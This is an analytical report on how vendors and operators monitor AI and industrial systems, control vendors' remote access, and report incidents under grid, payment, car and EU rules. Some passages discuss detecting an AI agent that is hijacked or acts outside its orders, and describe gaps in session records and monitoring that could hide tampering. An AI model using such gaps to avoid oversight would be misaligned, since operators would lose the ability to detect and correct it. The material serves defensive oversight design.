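Detection is harder on a classified network, which the government keeps apart from the public internet and opens only to people with security clearance. A vendor can install its classifiers inside the network to check each request and, if the records are also kept there, compare requests over time. But the vendor cannot freely send alerts back to its office. Even a safety signal might be sensitive, since a run of cyber alerts from one command would suggest what it was working on. New detectors would also have to wait for approval, as updates do when customers check them under confidential computing.

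Someone inside the network has to read the alerts, and each option has a weakness. The vendor's cleared employees could judge the alerts independently, but the Pentagon decides whether they get access. Vendor staff could instead work under supervision, as Microsoft's engineers did with escorts on Pentagon systems, but this suits repairs better than daily review. A cloud company that runs the network's computers may have cleared staff on site, but it has little reason to enforce another company's usage policy. The Pentagon's own security team would know who has permission to do what, as a company's would, but could not give the vendor an independent assessment.

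The Pentagon's and the vendor's interests differ mainly over enforcing limits on use. The Pentagon has at least as much interest as the vendor in detecting when an enemy hijacks an agent on a military network or the agent starts to act outside its orders. An agreement could therefore provide for security monitoring inside the network even if the parties never agree on usage limits. Under an "all lawful purposes" contract, that may be all the monitoring a vendor can expect, because a lawful use would not breach the contract or give the vendor a reason to act.

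## Vendor remote login: supervised sessions and disconnection

GSA's eyes-off rule governs what a vendor's staff may read. Some repairs also require the vendor's engineer to log in to the operator's system remotely, and a person who can repair a system can usually alter or stop it. Access rules therefore set conditions for remote sessions. If the conditions are too expensive to meet, or if the law forbids the connection, the operator or the vendor may switch it off, which also stops any monitoring that used it.

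### One repair, step by step

Suppose a power company runs an AI system that uses temperature and vibration measurements from its generators to predict failures about 30 days ahead. The system predicts the failure of a generator that the maintenance crew considers healthy, and the vendor's engineer needs to log in remotely to find out why.

In a well-controlled session, the vendor's engineer sends a request that names the machine, the work and the time needed. An employee who knows the plant approves a fixed period, such as two hours. The company's login system then switches on an account that belongs to this engineer alone and expires when the period ends. The engineer logs in with a password and a code from a phone, and connects to a jump host, a machine between the outside world and the plant's network. The jump host passes keystrokes to the AI server and screen images back, so the engineer's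 laptop never connects to the server directly. The jump host can also record everything that passes through it. An employee watches the same screen and can end the session at any moment. When the work is finished, the employee closes the session, the login system disables the account, and somebody checks that no other connection is still open.

| Step | Record it leaves | What the record can't show |
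|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked, for which machine, and why | Whether the stated reason is true |
| Approval | Who agreed, and for which hours | Whether the approver understood the work |
| Time-limited account | When the account was on; failed logins | Whether a thief had the engineer's password and phone |
| Jump host | Where the connection came from, when it started and ended, which machines it reached | What the engineer did on those machines |
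| Recording | Commands and screen images | What a program did after the engineer started it |
| Live observation | The observer's name and notes | Anything the observer failed to recognise |
| Cut-off | When and why the session ended; attempts to reconnect | Changes the engineer left behind |

Most of these records are logs. Only the recording resembles a content record, and it is often the one an investigator needs. If the AI system misses a real failure three weeks later, the logs will show that the engineer was on the server on Tuesday between two and four, but the recording may show that the engineer raised a warning threshold to get rid of the false alarm.

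Recordings are less useful when the engineer replaces the model itself. The screen may show only a single command that copies a file, and an observer cannot tell from that how the new version will behave. The power company would learn more by running last month's measurements through both versions and comparing the warnings. It also has to keep the recording on a computer that the vendor's account cannot reach, so that an attacker who takes over the account cannot delete the evidence.

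### What the electricity and payment-card rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which are security standards for North America's high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their failure could do to the grid. They are written for grid computers in general and apply to an AI system only if it does one of the jobs they cover.

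In 2016, FERC told NERC that a rule on vendors must require "logging and controlling" all remote sessions that third parties start, whether by a person or a machine (quoted in Alrich, 2016). FERC was particularly worried about sessions started by machines. Where the existing controls did not apply, a vendor's software could reach a grid system without credentials, over an unencrypted channel and without passing through an intermediate machine.

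The standard that followed, CIP-005, covers medium- and high-impact systems. People who log in remotely must pass through an intermediate machine and prove their identity in more than one way. The company must also have methods for identifying and disabling active vendor sessions, including connections between machines.

This is narrower than what FERC asked for. A company can find active sessions by looking at a list on its jump host, but that list may be empty an hour later. Most of the lasting record comes from a companion standard, CIP-007, which requires companies to log successful and failed logins and, on the most important systems, to keep the entries for at least 90 days. Neither standard requires companies to record what the vendor did. If the power company discovers the altered threshold in the fifth month, it may no longer have evidence of who changed it.

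The inclusion of machine connections matters for AI. When a vendor's program collects the generator's measurements every minute, no engineer is logging in, so the power company has no request to approve and no screen to watch. It can instead limit the addresses the program may contact, set an alarm for unusual volumes of data, and make sure an employee on every shift knows how to cut the connection.

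NERC later extended its vendor access rules to low-impact sites, such as small power stations and substations. It collected data about them from August to October 2019. That December it published a report recommending the extension, and its board then started work on a rule with much the same aims as CIP-005, plus the detection of malicious communications (NERC, 2022). The resulting rule, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026, more than six years after the data collection, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a guide by one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

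| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires for vendor access |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems with outside network connections | Intermediate machine and stronger login for people; ways to find and disable active vendor sessions |
| CIP-003-9 | Low-impact sites that allow vendor remote access | Ways to find and disable vendor access, and to detect malicious traffic in it |
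| CIP-003-11 | Low-impact sites | Adds login checks for remote users, protection of their credentials in transit, and detection of malicious traffic from any source |
| Payment-card standard | Systems that handle card data | Vendor accounts switched on only when needed, and watched while in use |

The last row refers to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data. It requires a company to enable a vendor's account only while the work is being done and to monitor it for unexpected activity. A vendor that logs in to many customers' premises must use different credentials for each. The standard also requires companies to log every action by a person with administrative rights and keep the logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis.

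The bank in the earlier examples would therefore have to keep better records of an integrator's engineer's work than the power company would, if that work involved card data. Card companies have good reason to be strict. In 2013 criminals used credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the US retailer Target and took about 40 million card numbers. No AI system was involved, but an integrator's account on a payment agent would give attackers the same kind of access.

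### Detection without a deadline for response

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the next version of the low-impact rule in March. CIP-003-9 requires companies to look for malicious communications only in their vendors' traffic, while CIP-003-11 requires them to look in all traffic into and out of low-impact systems. The wider search could catch an intruder using an employee's stolen password, who would not appear in vendor traffic. FERC's main concern is a coordinated attack on many small sites, which could do far more harm than an attack on any one of them. NERC's draft plan (2024) gives companies 36 months to comply, so the wider duty would start in 2029.

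Two people objected to the standard during the consultation. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that stayed hidden inside US infrastructure networks. Haddad argued that detection without a response lets intruders stay and move on to other systems. Michael Ravnitzky wanted mandatory response times and tighter rules on vendor access. FERC declined both requests. It noted that companies must already have an incident response plan for low-impact systems, and it encouraged NERC to work on response times in future guidance.

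FERC is right that companies have a duty to respond, but a plan can satisfy the standard without anyone being awake to carry it out. The ability to disable a vendor's session is of little use at night if the only person who knows how is asleep. FERC's cost estimates suggest that arrangements at small companies may be thin. It expects each of 406 small companies to spend about $19,000 on implementation and $14,938 on paperwork over three years. Neither figure appears to include staff to read the alerts.

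### What federal auditors found

FERC staff audit several grid companies each year and publish the lessons without naming the companies. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that most security processes met the mandatory requirements. The failures it describes involved ordinary computer systems, and several happened because a company handed a task to a vendor and stopped checking it.

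One company had hired a vendor to keep its firewall rules up to date and limited to what was necessary. The vendor didn't do the work, and the company had no control to detect this, so unnecessary routes into and out of its network stayed open. Another company relied on a vendor to test, every 24 months, a cloud-based system for controlling physical entry, and the vendor missed the deadline. A third contracted out most of its compliance programme without overseeing it.

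In a fourth case, the company used a cloud service to check the second proof of identity that people had to give before connecting remotely to devices inside its protected network. It had no documented agreement with the cloud company about roles, responsibilities or security controls, so it had nothing in writing about who would act if the service failed or an attacker got into it.

No lesson in the 2025 report, or in its list of recommendations from 2017 to 2024, deals with a company that could not find or disable an active vendor session. The closest are older suggestions about how people connect, such as allowing a remote computer no other network connections during a session. This does not show that the controls work, because the report describes no test in which an auditor asked a company to find a live session and cut it, and the audits cover only a few companies a year. The failures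 it describes suggest that companies are better at writing controls down than at noticing when a vendor neglects them.

The auditors also found that the standards conflict with cloud services in ways that would affect a hosted AI system. The current CIP standards date from when companies kept their equipment on their own premises. A grid company must check the background of people with access to certain systems, but it may be unable to check a cloud company's employees. It must also assess those systems for weaknesses, and a cloud company is unlikely to let a customer actively probe its computers. Some vendors advertised their cloud services as compliant when the services met only one of the relevant standards, and their customers failed audits as a result. For now, FERC advises operators of medium- and high-impact systems to check that those systems have no components in the cloud.

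Under that advice, the power company can either keep its prediction system on its own premises and let the vendor in through the jump host, or keep the hosted version away from any protected function. NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards that would better suit cloud and other outside services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). A separate set of eleven revised standards will make it easier for grid companies to run several virtual machines on shared equipment. They take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

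### AI in industrial control systems

Only one of the documents on remote access deals specifically with AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published it in December 2025.

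The agencies' main advice about access is to avoid a permanent connection into the plant. The plant should push data out to the AI system, so that neither the system nor whoever controls it needs one. Where data has to cross into the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and an audited staging area. Any new remote connection should go through the same approval process and jump hosts the operator already uses for other vendors.

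In the power company's case, the generator's sensors would send copies of their measurements to a server outside the control network. The vendor's engineer would log in to that server and could repair the prediction system there without being able to reach the generator. An attacker with the engineer's password could falsify predictions, which might lead the crew to dismantle a healthy machine, but could not stop the generator directly. The company loses little monitoring under this arrangement as long as the AI system only gives advice. The arrangement cannot work for AI that adjusts the equipment itself, and the agencies want a person involved in most such uses.

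The advice on logs goes further than the CIP standards. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of AI components and give the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Without that identity, if an AI agent used the vendor engineer's account to change a setting, an investigator would start by questioning the engineer.

The agencies would also have operators ask vendors for a good deal before buying:

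- details of any AI in the product and of where its model runs
- how the vendor gets at the operator's data, especially from abroad
- whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor
- a way for the operator to turn AI features on and off
- a warning if the vendor learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

Asking for a product that works without contacting the vendor can conflict with asking the vendor for warnings about bad advice, because a vendor often learns that its AI gives bad advice by watching it in use. If every operator insists on a product that never contacts the vendor, the vendor will know of few faults to warn them about unless operators report them. The power company could reduce the problem by sending the vendor a monthly file of wrong predictions, with the plant's name and layout removed.

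### Microsoft's digital escorts

A person who supervises a remote session has to understand what is being done in it. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, which required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft complied by using "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances. An engineer would file a request, for example to change a firewall or fix a bug, and an escort would accept it and enter the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. The reporting concerned ordinary cloud computers, not AI.

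Many of the escorts had far less technical skill than the people they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement said the escorts would have no idea if a program with a harmless name like "fix servers" did something harmful.

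The escorts probably had enough time for the work. At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month, according to an employee, which means fewer than 20 each. On paper, every session had an approved request, a cleared American at the keyboard and a person watching each command. All the steps in the earlier table took place, but the live observation gave almost no protection because the observer could not recognise an attack.

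Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors worked in a manner consistent with US government requirements. It said that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review process checked requests for danger. An engineer who dictates commands to an escort does lack direct access but still largely controls what happens, so indirect access can allow nearly as much damage.

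ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the Defense Department in early 2025 described the use of escorts for staff without clearances but did not mention that some of those staff were in China. The Pentagon could therefore have approved the plan without knowing where they were.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said that engineers based in China would no longer work on the Pentagon's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August the department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit of the programme. In September the department changed its cloud rules to bar vendors from using staff in China and other adversary countries for this work, and to require detailed records of maintenance by other foreign engineers.

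The ban removed one route for Chinese intelligence, which can compel people in China to cooperate. How much harm it prevented is unknown, because ProPublica did not report any proven sabotage or theft through the escort arrangement. The government also lost the help of engineers who knew the systems well, and it has not published anything about whether repairs now take longer. The new record-keeping rule may do more for monitoring than the ban, because a skilled reviewer can read the commands afterwards even if the escort did not understand them, though this only catches an attack after it has happened. For risky changes, an operator could have a qualified engineer read a program before anyone runs it, or could test it first on a copy of the system.

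### Connected cars in Massachusetts

Modern cars send information about their condition to the manufacturer over a mobile network. In November 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law meant to end manufacturers' exclusive hold on this data. Starting with model year 2022, manufacturers that sold such cars in the state had to provide an open platform through which owners and independent garages could read the data and, with the owner's permission, send commands for repair and diagnosis.

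Subaru and Kia responded by switching off their connected services on new cars in the state. Subaru said it could not comply because the platform the law required did not exist. Owners lost remote starting and emergency assistance, among other services. The manufacturers presumably also lost fault reports from those cars, and so some chance of noticing defects early. These services did not depend on an AI system.

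In June 2023 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, told manufacturers that federal safety law overrode the state's and that they should not comply with the state law, because an open remote platform might let an attacker send commands to many moving cars. Two months later it accepted that manufacturers could comply safely by giving garages access over a short-range wireless link, such as Bluetooth, since an attacker would then have to be near the car. The manufacturers' trade association had meanwhile sued the state, arguing that federal law took precedence. A federal district judge rejected the challenge in February 2025, and the association appealed.

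The regulator's change of position weakens Subaru's claim that compliance was impossible, at least from August 2023, though the company had to decide about its 2022 models long before then. The law evidently caused the disconnection, since both companies limited it to Massachusetts and Subaru publicly blamed the law. But the law did not force them to disconnect cars, since other manufacturers kept selling connected cars in the state. Companies that disliked the law also had a motive to make its drawbacks visible to drivers.

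It is harder to say how much risk the disconnection removed. The danger the regulator described would have come from the open platform, which the two companies never built. Connected services have weaknesses too. In 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues showed that a flaw in a Kia web portal let them control functions such as door locks using only a car's licence plate. Their attack worked on any car with the necessary hardware, whether or not its owner subscribed to Kia's service. Turning off a service may therefore leave the equipment open to attack, and an operator that wants to remove the risk has to check that the equipment itself no longer accepts commands.

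### Did electricity companies disconnect to avoid the standards?

The early CIP standards gave electricity companies a reason to remove connections. They applied mainly to equipment that used a routable protocol, which can carry data from one network to another, as internet protocols do. A substation that communicated over a simple line between two devices could fall outside the standards. A company could therefore reduce its legal duties by replacing a modern connection with an older type or by not installing the modern one.

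Control Global's *Senate Hearings on Smart Grid*, a 2009 trade blog post, claims that many utilities were doing this on their transmission systems. As evidence, it contrasts those removals with the enthusiasm for internet connections in new "smart grid" projects, many of them on the local distribution networks that the standards excluded. The comparison is suggestive, but the US government was funding smart grid projects at the time, which could explain the difference. The post gives no figures.

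An article in Municipal InfoNet (2025) describes the same calculation under later versions of the standards. It argues that most utilities cannot afford network connections and monitoring at every substation, so they limit the connections to reduce the number of requirements they must meet. As a result, they see less of what happens in the substation, including any unwanted activity.

Both pieces come from people close to the industry, and the rules clearly create the incentive they describe, so some companies probably did remove or avoid connections for this reason. Neither piece shows how many did, and companies had other reasons to keep old lines, such as cost and a justified fear of hackers. Proving the effect would require counting connections before and after the standards took effect and comparing the change with similar networks the standards don't cover. The evidence that the rules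 caused this is therefore much weaker than in Massachusetts, where Subaru named the law as its reason.

A substation without an outside network connection is hard to attack from another continent, and a stolen vendor password is useless there. But its operator may learn of a failing transformer only when a technician visits, and may not notice an intruder who gets in another way, such as through an infected laptop that a contractor plugs in.

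The newer rules create a similar incentive. CIP-003-9 applies only to low-impact sites "that allow vendor electronic remote access", according to MRO's *Planning for CIP-003-9 and Vendor Electronic Remote Access*, so a company can avoid the duty by ending that access. That would be sensible for some small sites, because a vendor who logs in once a year can visit instead. CIP-003-11 will make the duty harder to avoid. Its detection requirement depends on whether the site has an outside network connection, so a company that ends vendor access but keeps the connection for its own staff will still have to look for malicious traffic.

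### Lithuania's ban on vendor control of solar and wind plants

Lithuania's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that bars manufacturers from countries it regards as threats to national security, above all China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants larger than 100 kilowatts. The ban applied to new plants from May 2025, and existing plants had another year to adapt. China makes much of the world's solar equipment, including inverters, which convert a panel's current into the kind the grid uses. Manufacturers often connect inverters to their own cloud service to watch for faults, install software updates and change settings.

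There is good evidence that such control is dangerous. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. It also reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese equipment. A manufacturer that can turn off thousands of plants at once could destabilise a grid the size of Lithuania's, and the manufacturer's government could order it to do so.

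The law made plant owners responsible for putting a control system between their equipment and the outside world, run by themselves or by a supplier the law accepts. It did not provide a public service to replace the manufacturers' monitoring. A large wind company with its own control room can meet this requirement fairly easily. The owner of a 150-kilowatt solar roof probably has no engineers and would have to pay a local service company to watch the plant and install updates. If the owner delays this, faults may go unnoticed, and known security holes may stay open longer because the manufacturer can no longer fix them remotely.

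The substitute also covers fewer inverters. A manufacturer that monitors 50,000 inverters of one type can recognise from the first hundred failures that a component is wearing out early, while a Lithuanian service company may monitor only 200 inverters of that type. The law's effect on control is certain because it forbids the access outright. Its effect on monitoring depends on what each owner arranged, and nothing comparable to FERC's audits has measured the results.

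The 100-kilowatt limit does not cover smaller systems, which a manufacturer could still control in large numbers. Ten thousand homes with 10-kilowatt systems add up to 100 megawatts, as much as a large wind farm. American auditors encountered one company that operated more than 500 small plants with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, roughly the output of a large power station.

The United States has so far taken a milder approach to foreign access. MRO's *Recommendation to Industry on NERC Level 2 Alert* reports that a 2023 NERC data request confirmed an increase in authorised remote access from abroad to critical grid equipment, for monitoring, maintenance and in some cases control. In June 2025 NERC sent recommendations, rather than a ban, to the companies that own and operate power plants. The recommendations preserve more of the vendors' monitoring than a ban would,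 but they also leave more of the risk in place.

A Lithuanian owner could get some of the advantages of both by following the advice on AI in control systems and sending the manufacturer a one-way copy of the plant's measurements, if the owner is willing to share them and the law allows it. The manufacturer could still warn that a cooling fan was about to fail, but only someone working for the owner could shut down the inverter.

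## Incident reporting when the vendor sees the fault first

The vendor of a hosted AI system may notice a fault before the operator does, and the operator then depends on the vendor for a warning. Similarly, a solar plant's owner may depend on a manufacturer that receives the plant's measurements to warn of a failing fan. If a fault in the AI system is serious enough to report, a slow warning also delays the report to the regulator, because reporting deadlines usually start when a particular company learns of the incident.

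### From the first alarm to the regulator

Suppose a vendor's update causes a fault in the payment agent it hosts for a bank. The vendor first has to notice the fault, for example because its software counts more errors than usual. It then has to work out which customers are affected and tell them, and its lawyers may want to check the message before it goes out. Someone at the bank then has to read and understand the message and decide whether the fault is serious enough to report, a step financial regulators call classification. The bank writes to its supervisor only after these steps.

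The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the law on technology risk in finance, requires companies to report "major" incidents. The criteria include the number of clients and transactions affected, the duration, the countries involved and the losses, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate financial supervision. Neither the vendor nor the bank has all of this information. The vendor knows what changed in the agent and when, and the bank knows whose money went missing. The bank can find the misdirected payments in its own books once it knows what to look for, but it may need the vendor's logs to tell when they began.

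The first DORA report requires little information, and a bank can usually write it without the vendor's help. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires it to describe the incident, give the time of detection and explain how the bank discovered it. The second report adds when the incident began, which parts of the system it affected and any technical traces an attacker left. The third must give the root cause, and the vendor may be the only one who knows it if the fault is in a hosted agent.

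### Whose knowledge starts the clock

The deadlines range from hours to weeks. The table's deadlines for the EU's AI Act come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Runs from | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, first report | Financial company to its supervisor | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours | Classification as major; the company's awareness | Since January 2025 |
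| DORA, later reports | The same | 72 hours, then one month | The first report, then the second | Since January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Vendor of a high-risk system to the national authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the vendor or, "where applicable", the operator | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |
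| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model to the state | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state | 15 days | The developer's discovery | Since January 2026 |
| US securities rule, Regulation S-P | Service provider to the securities firm | 72 hours | The provider's awareness of a breach | For larger firms, since December 2025 |

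The two state laws cover dangerous failures of the most powerful models, such as a developer losing control of one. A bank whose agent misdirects payments would probably not learn of the fault through either law. Regulation S-P is more relevant to the bank because it limits how long a vendor may take to tell its customer, as GSA's 72-hour notice does for federal contractors. But Regulation S-P concerns unauthorised access to customer information, so it would not cover a faulty update that exposes nobody's data. DORA addresses how vendors notify customers through the terms it requires in contracts with suppliers.

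DORA also allows a first report after the 24-hour limit if the company had not yet classified the incident as major. The company then has four hours from when it does so. A bank still waiting for its vendor's logs could therefore send its first report on the third day without missing the deadline, although its supervisor may ask why the decision took so long. The European Commission counts the 24 hours from when the financial company becomes aware of the incident, and nothing in the regulation treats a vendor's knowledge as the bank's.

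Companies that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority before it passes and explain why. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, smaller financial companies can generally wait until noon on the next working day, but banks cannot do so for the first two reports.

### One fault, two contracts

Suppose a bank in the Netherlands uses a payment agent like the one described earlier to send 100 payments an hour, day and night. At 06:00 on Monday the vendor installs an update that makes the agent misread some bills and send one payment in ten to the wrong account. The vendor's engineers notice at 08:00.

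In one scenario, the bank collects the agent's log every few minutes, and its software raises an alarm at 08:30 because some payments are going to accounts that do not match the name on the bill. In the other, the bank has no access to the log, and its contract gives the vendor 72 hours to report a fault, all of which the vendor uses. The bank cannot judge how serious the fault is until Thursday evening, when the vendor sends the list of affected payments. In both scenarios, the bank classifies the incident as major and sends each report at the last permitted moment.

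| Step | Bank reads the log itself | Bank waits for a 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | Monday 06:00 | Monday 06:00 |
| Vendor notices | Monday 08:00 | Monday 08:00 |
| Bank becomes aware | Monday 08:30 | Thursday 08:00 |
| Bank stops the agent's payments | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 08:30 |
| Payments sent to wrong accounts | 30 | 745 |
| Bank classifies the incident as major | Monday 12:00 | Thursday 20:00 |
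| First report due | Monday 16:00 | Thursday 24:00 |
| Second report due | Thursday 16:00 | Sunday 24:00 |

The supervisor hears about the fault 80 hours later in the second version, yet both banks meet DORA's deadlines and both vendors may have kept to their contracts. Of the 745 misdirected payments, 725 left the bank after the vendor had noticed the fault.

A real bank would probably hear from angry customers before Thursday. Its 24 hours might then start on Monday afternoon, but the first few complaints would look like ordinary disputes, and it is debatable when such complaints make a bank "aware" of an incident. Even so, the staff taking the calls would not know that an update had caused the errors or that the agent was still making them.

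Log access is one way to close the gap, but it gives early warning only if someone has set up an alarm on the log. The vendor could also phone the bank. A call at 08:15 on Monday would have let the bank stop the agent sooner than its own alarm did. The bank could ask for such a call in its contract, along with a list of affected payments within a few hours. It would then also get calls about faults that turn out to be harmless, because a vendor with an hour to decide will tend to call when in doubt.

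The comparison assumes that the incident is major in both versions. With only 30 wrong payments, the bank might well conclude that it is not major, and the supervisor would then receive no report. So good access can reduce the number of DORA reports, because a company that stops a fault early keeps it small. This makes report counts a poor measure of how well banks monitor their systems.

### The first year of DORA reports

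The first statistics cover 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each company under the law. They cover financial technology in general, and the European Supervisory Authorities do not say how many incidents involved AI systems. Banks reported more than 60% of the incidents and payment companies another 16%. Both groups had reported similar incidents since 2018 under an older payments law, so their high shares may partly reflect their practice at reporting.

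Failures at third parties caused 29% of the incidents, or about 980. "Third party" includes other financial companies and infrastructure operators as well as technology suppliers, so the figure covers more than software vendors' faults. It can also count the same failure many times, because each affected company files its own report. Many small banks in one group often use the same supplier, so a single breakdown can generate dozens of reports. Some of the monthly peaks came from single events that affected many companies. On 27 February a storage fault took TARGET2, the system that settles large payments in euros, out of service for about ten hours, and on 28 April a blackout hit Spain and Portugal.

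The total leaves out about 15% of the incidents that companies notified in 2025, because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026. Incidents at suppliers may be over-represented among these, since a bank that must wait for its vendor's explanation will take longer to write a final report. If so, the true share of third-party failures is somewhat higher than 29%. The authorities also rejected about 7% of submissions for poor data and warn that companies still apply the reporting rules differently.

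Two thirds of the incidents disrupted few or no clients and transactions, and only 10% were cybersecurity incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that companies may have detected and contained incidents quickly, and cautiously take the low share of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that safeguards work. Both may be true, but the published figures do not establish either. They include no detection times, and a low count of attacks could also result from poor detection, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

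The complete set of DORA reports on an incident gives supervisors the time it began, the time the company detected it and how the company found out. From these reports, supervisors could calculate how long companies took to discover failures at their suppliers and how often the supplier told them. They have not published either figure.

When a failure affects many financial companies, DORA allows their supplier, under certain conditions, to combine the information and file the report for all of them. Supervisors then get one account from the company that knows the cause, instead of a partial one from each customer. This saves the customers paperwork during an emergency, but they still need a separate warning early enough to stop their AI agents.

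### When the operator sees the harm first

For high-risk AI systems, the operator often has to inform the vendor instead. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the vendor reports to the authority, but the operator may see the harm first. With the hosted recruitment service, for example, the retailer's recruiters would probably notice the missing local applicants before the vendor did. The operator must tell the vendor immediately, and the vendor's report depends on that message, as the bank's report depended on the message from its vendor.

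The vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The article does not specify when the operator's awareness counts. On one reading, a retailer that waits ten days before calling its vendor leaves the vendor only five days to report. It seems more natural to read the phrase as covering cases where the operator has to make the report itself, since a vendor can hardly meet a deadline it doesn't know has started. Either way, a vendor would be wise to require its operators to notify it quickly.

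According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance would treat the vendor as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The retailer would then take over the vendor's duties, which include investigating the incident, assessing the risk and correcting the fault. It could do little of this for a hosted service, because it has no access to the model and, as explained earlier, perhaps no logs. The authority would get a report on time, but an investigation would still have to wait for the vendor.

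Article 73 also protects evidence. Until the vendor has told the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the cause. The wording covers investigations rather than emergency repairs, so a vendor can presumably still switch off a harmful system at once. Vendors usually respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version. A cautious vendor would also keep a copy of the faulty one, because an authority that arrives two weeks later could learn little from the repaired system.

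Many incidents in finance will not come under Article 73. The payment agent is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although credit scoring is. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the draft guidance, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under the sector's own rules. Article 73 limits this exception to vendors that are themselves subject to such rules. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system would clearly qualify, but a software company that sells one to a bank may not. One fault could then lead to a DORA report from the bank within hours and an AI Act report from the vendor up to 15 days later.

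### What carmakers know about crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers and some operators to report crashes if either of two kinds of AI system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The first is Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person must watch the road. The second is an automated driving system, which does all the driving, as in a robotaxi.

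The third amendment of the order, in effect since 16 June 2025, sets the current terms. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated how many reports to expect and announced that the order would continue in this form while the agency prepares to make it a permanent regulation.

| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
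| Report by the 15th of the next month | None | Less serious crashes, for example with damage above $1,000 |
| Expected first reports a year | 3,704 | 5,425, of which 2,810 within five days |
| Companies expected to report | 43 | 67 |

The five days run from "notice", which the order defines broadly. A complaint, a lawsuit, a news article and a signal from the car all count, even if the company has not checked the facts. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one without them, simply because it learns of more. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and a manufacturer without such links may never hear of a crash unless the owner calls.

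Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 crash reports involving driver assistance, about 85% of the total, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Nine manufacturers submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through data sent by the cars. The combined share for all other manufacturers works out to about a quarter.

More Teslas may crash with the system on, because their drivers use it more or because it performs differently. The order collects no mileage data, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. Still, nine other manufacturers fitted lane centring, which Level 2 driving needs, to 54% of their 2023 models, so it is hard to believe that their systems were in use in so few serious crashes. The NTSB concluded that manufacturers probably underreport these crashes, but could not estimate by how much.

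Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Fords with the company's hands-free system switched on. On 24 February, one hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the other car's driver. Ford was collecting data on where the Ford's driver was looking, and the last sample was taken six seconds before the impact. Yet the company did not learn of the crash until nearly two weeks later, from a post on an internet forum its staff followed. On 3 March, another Ford hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. Ford's data from its car end 23 seconds before the crash, and the company found out a month later, when federal investigators contacted it.

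Ford was therefore receiving live data from both cars but did not know that they had crashed. Its data programmes were meant to study how the driving system worked and did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Of the 35 reports that Ford submitted up to the end of 2025, at most two began with data from the car. Access helps a vendor notice a fault only if somebody has decided what to look for, and the same is true of a bank that keeps a log but has no alarm.

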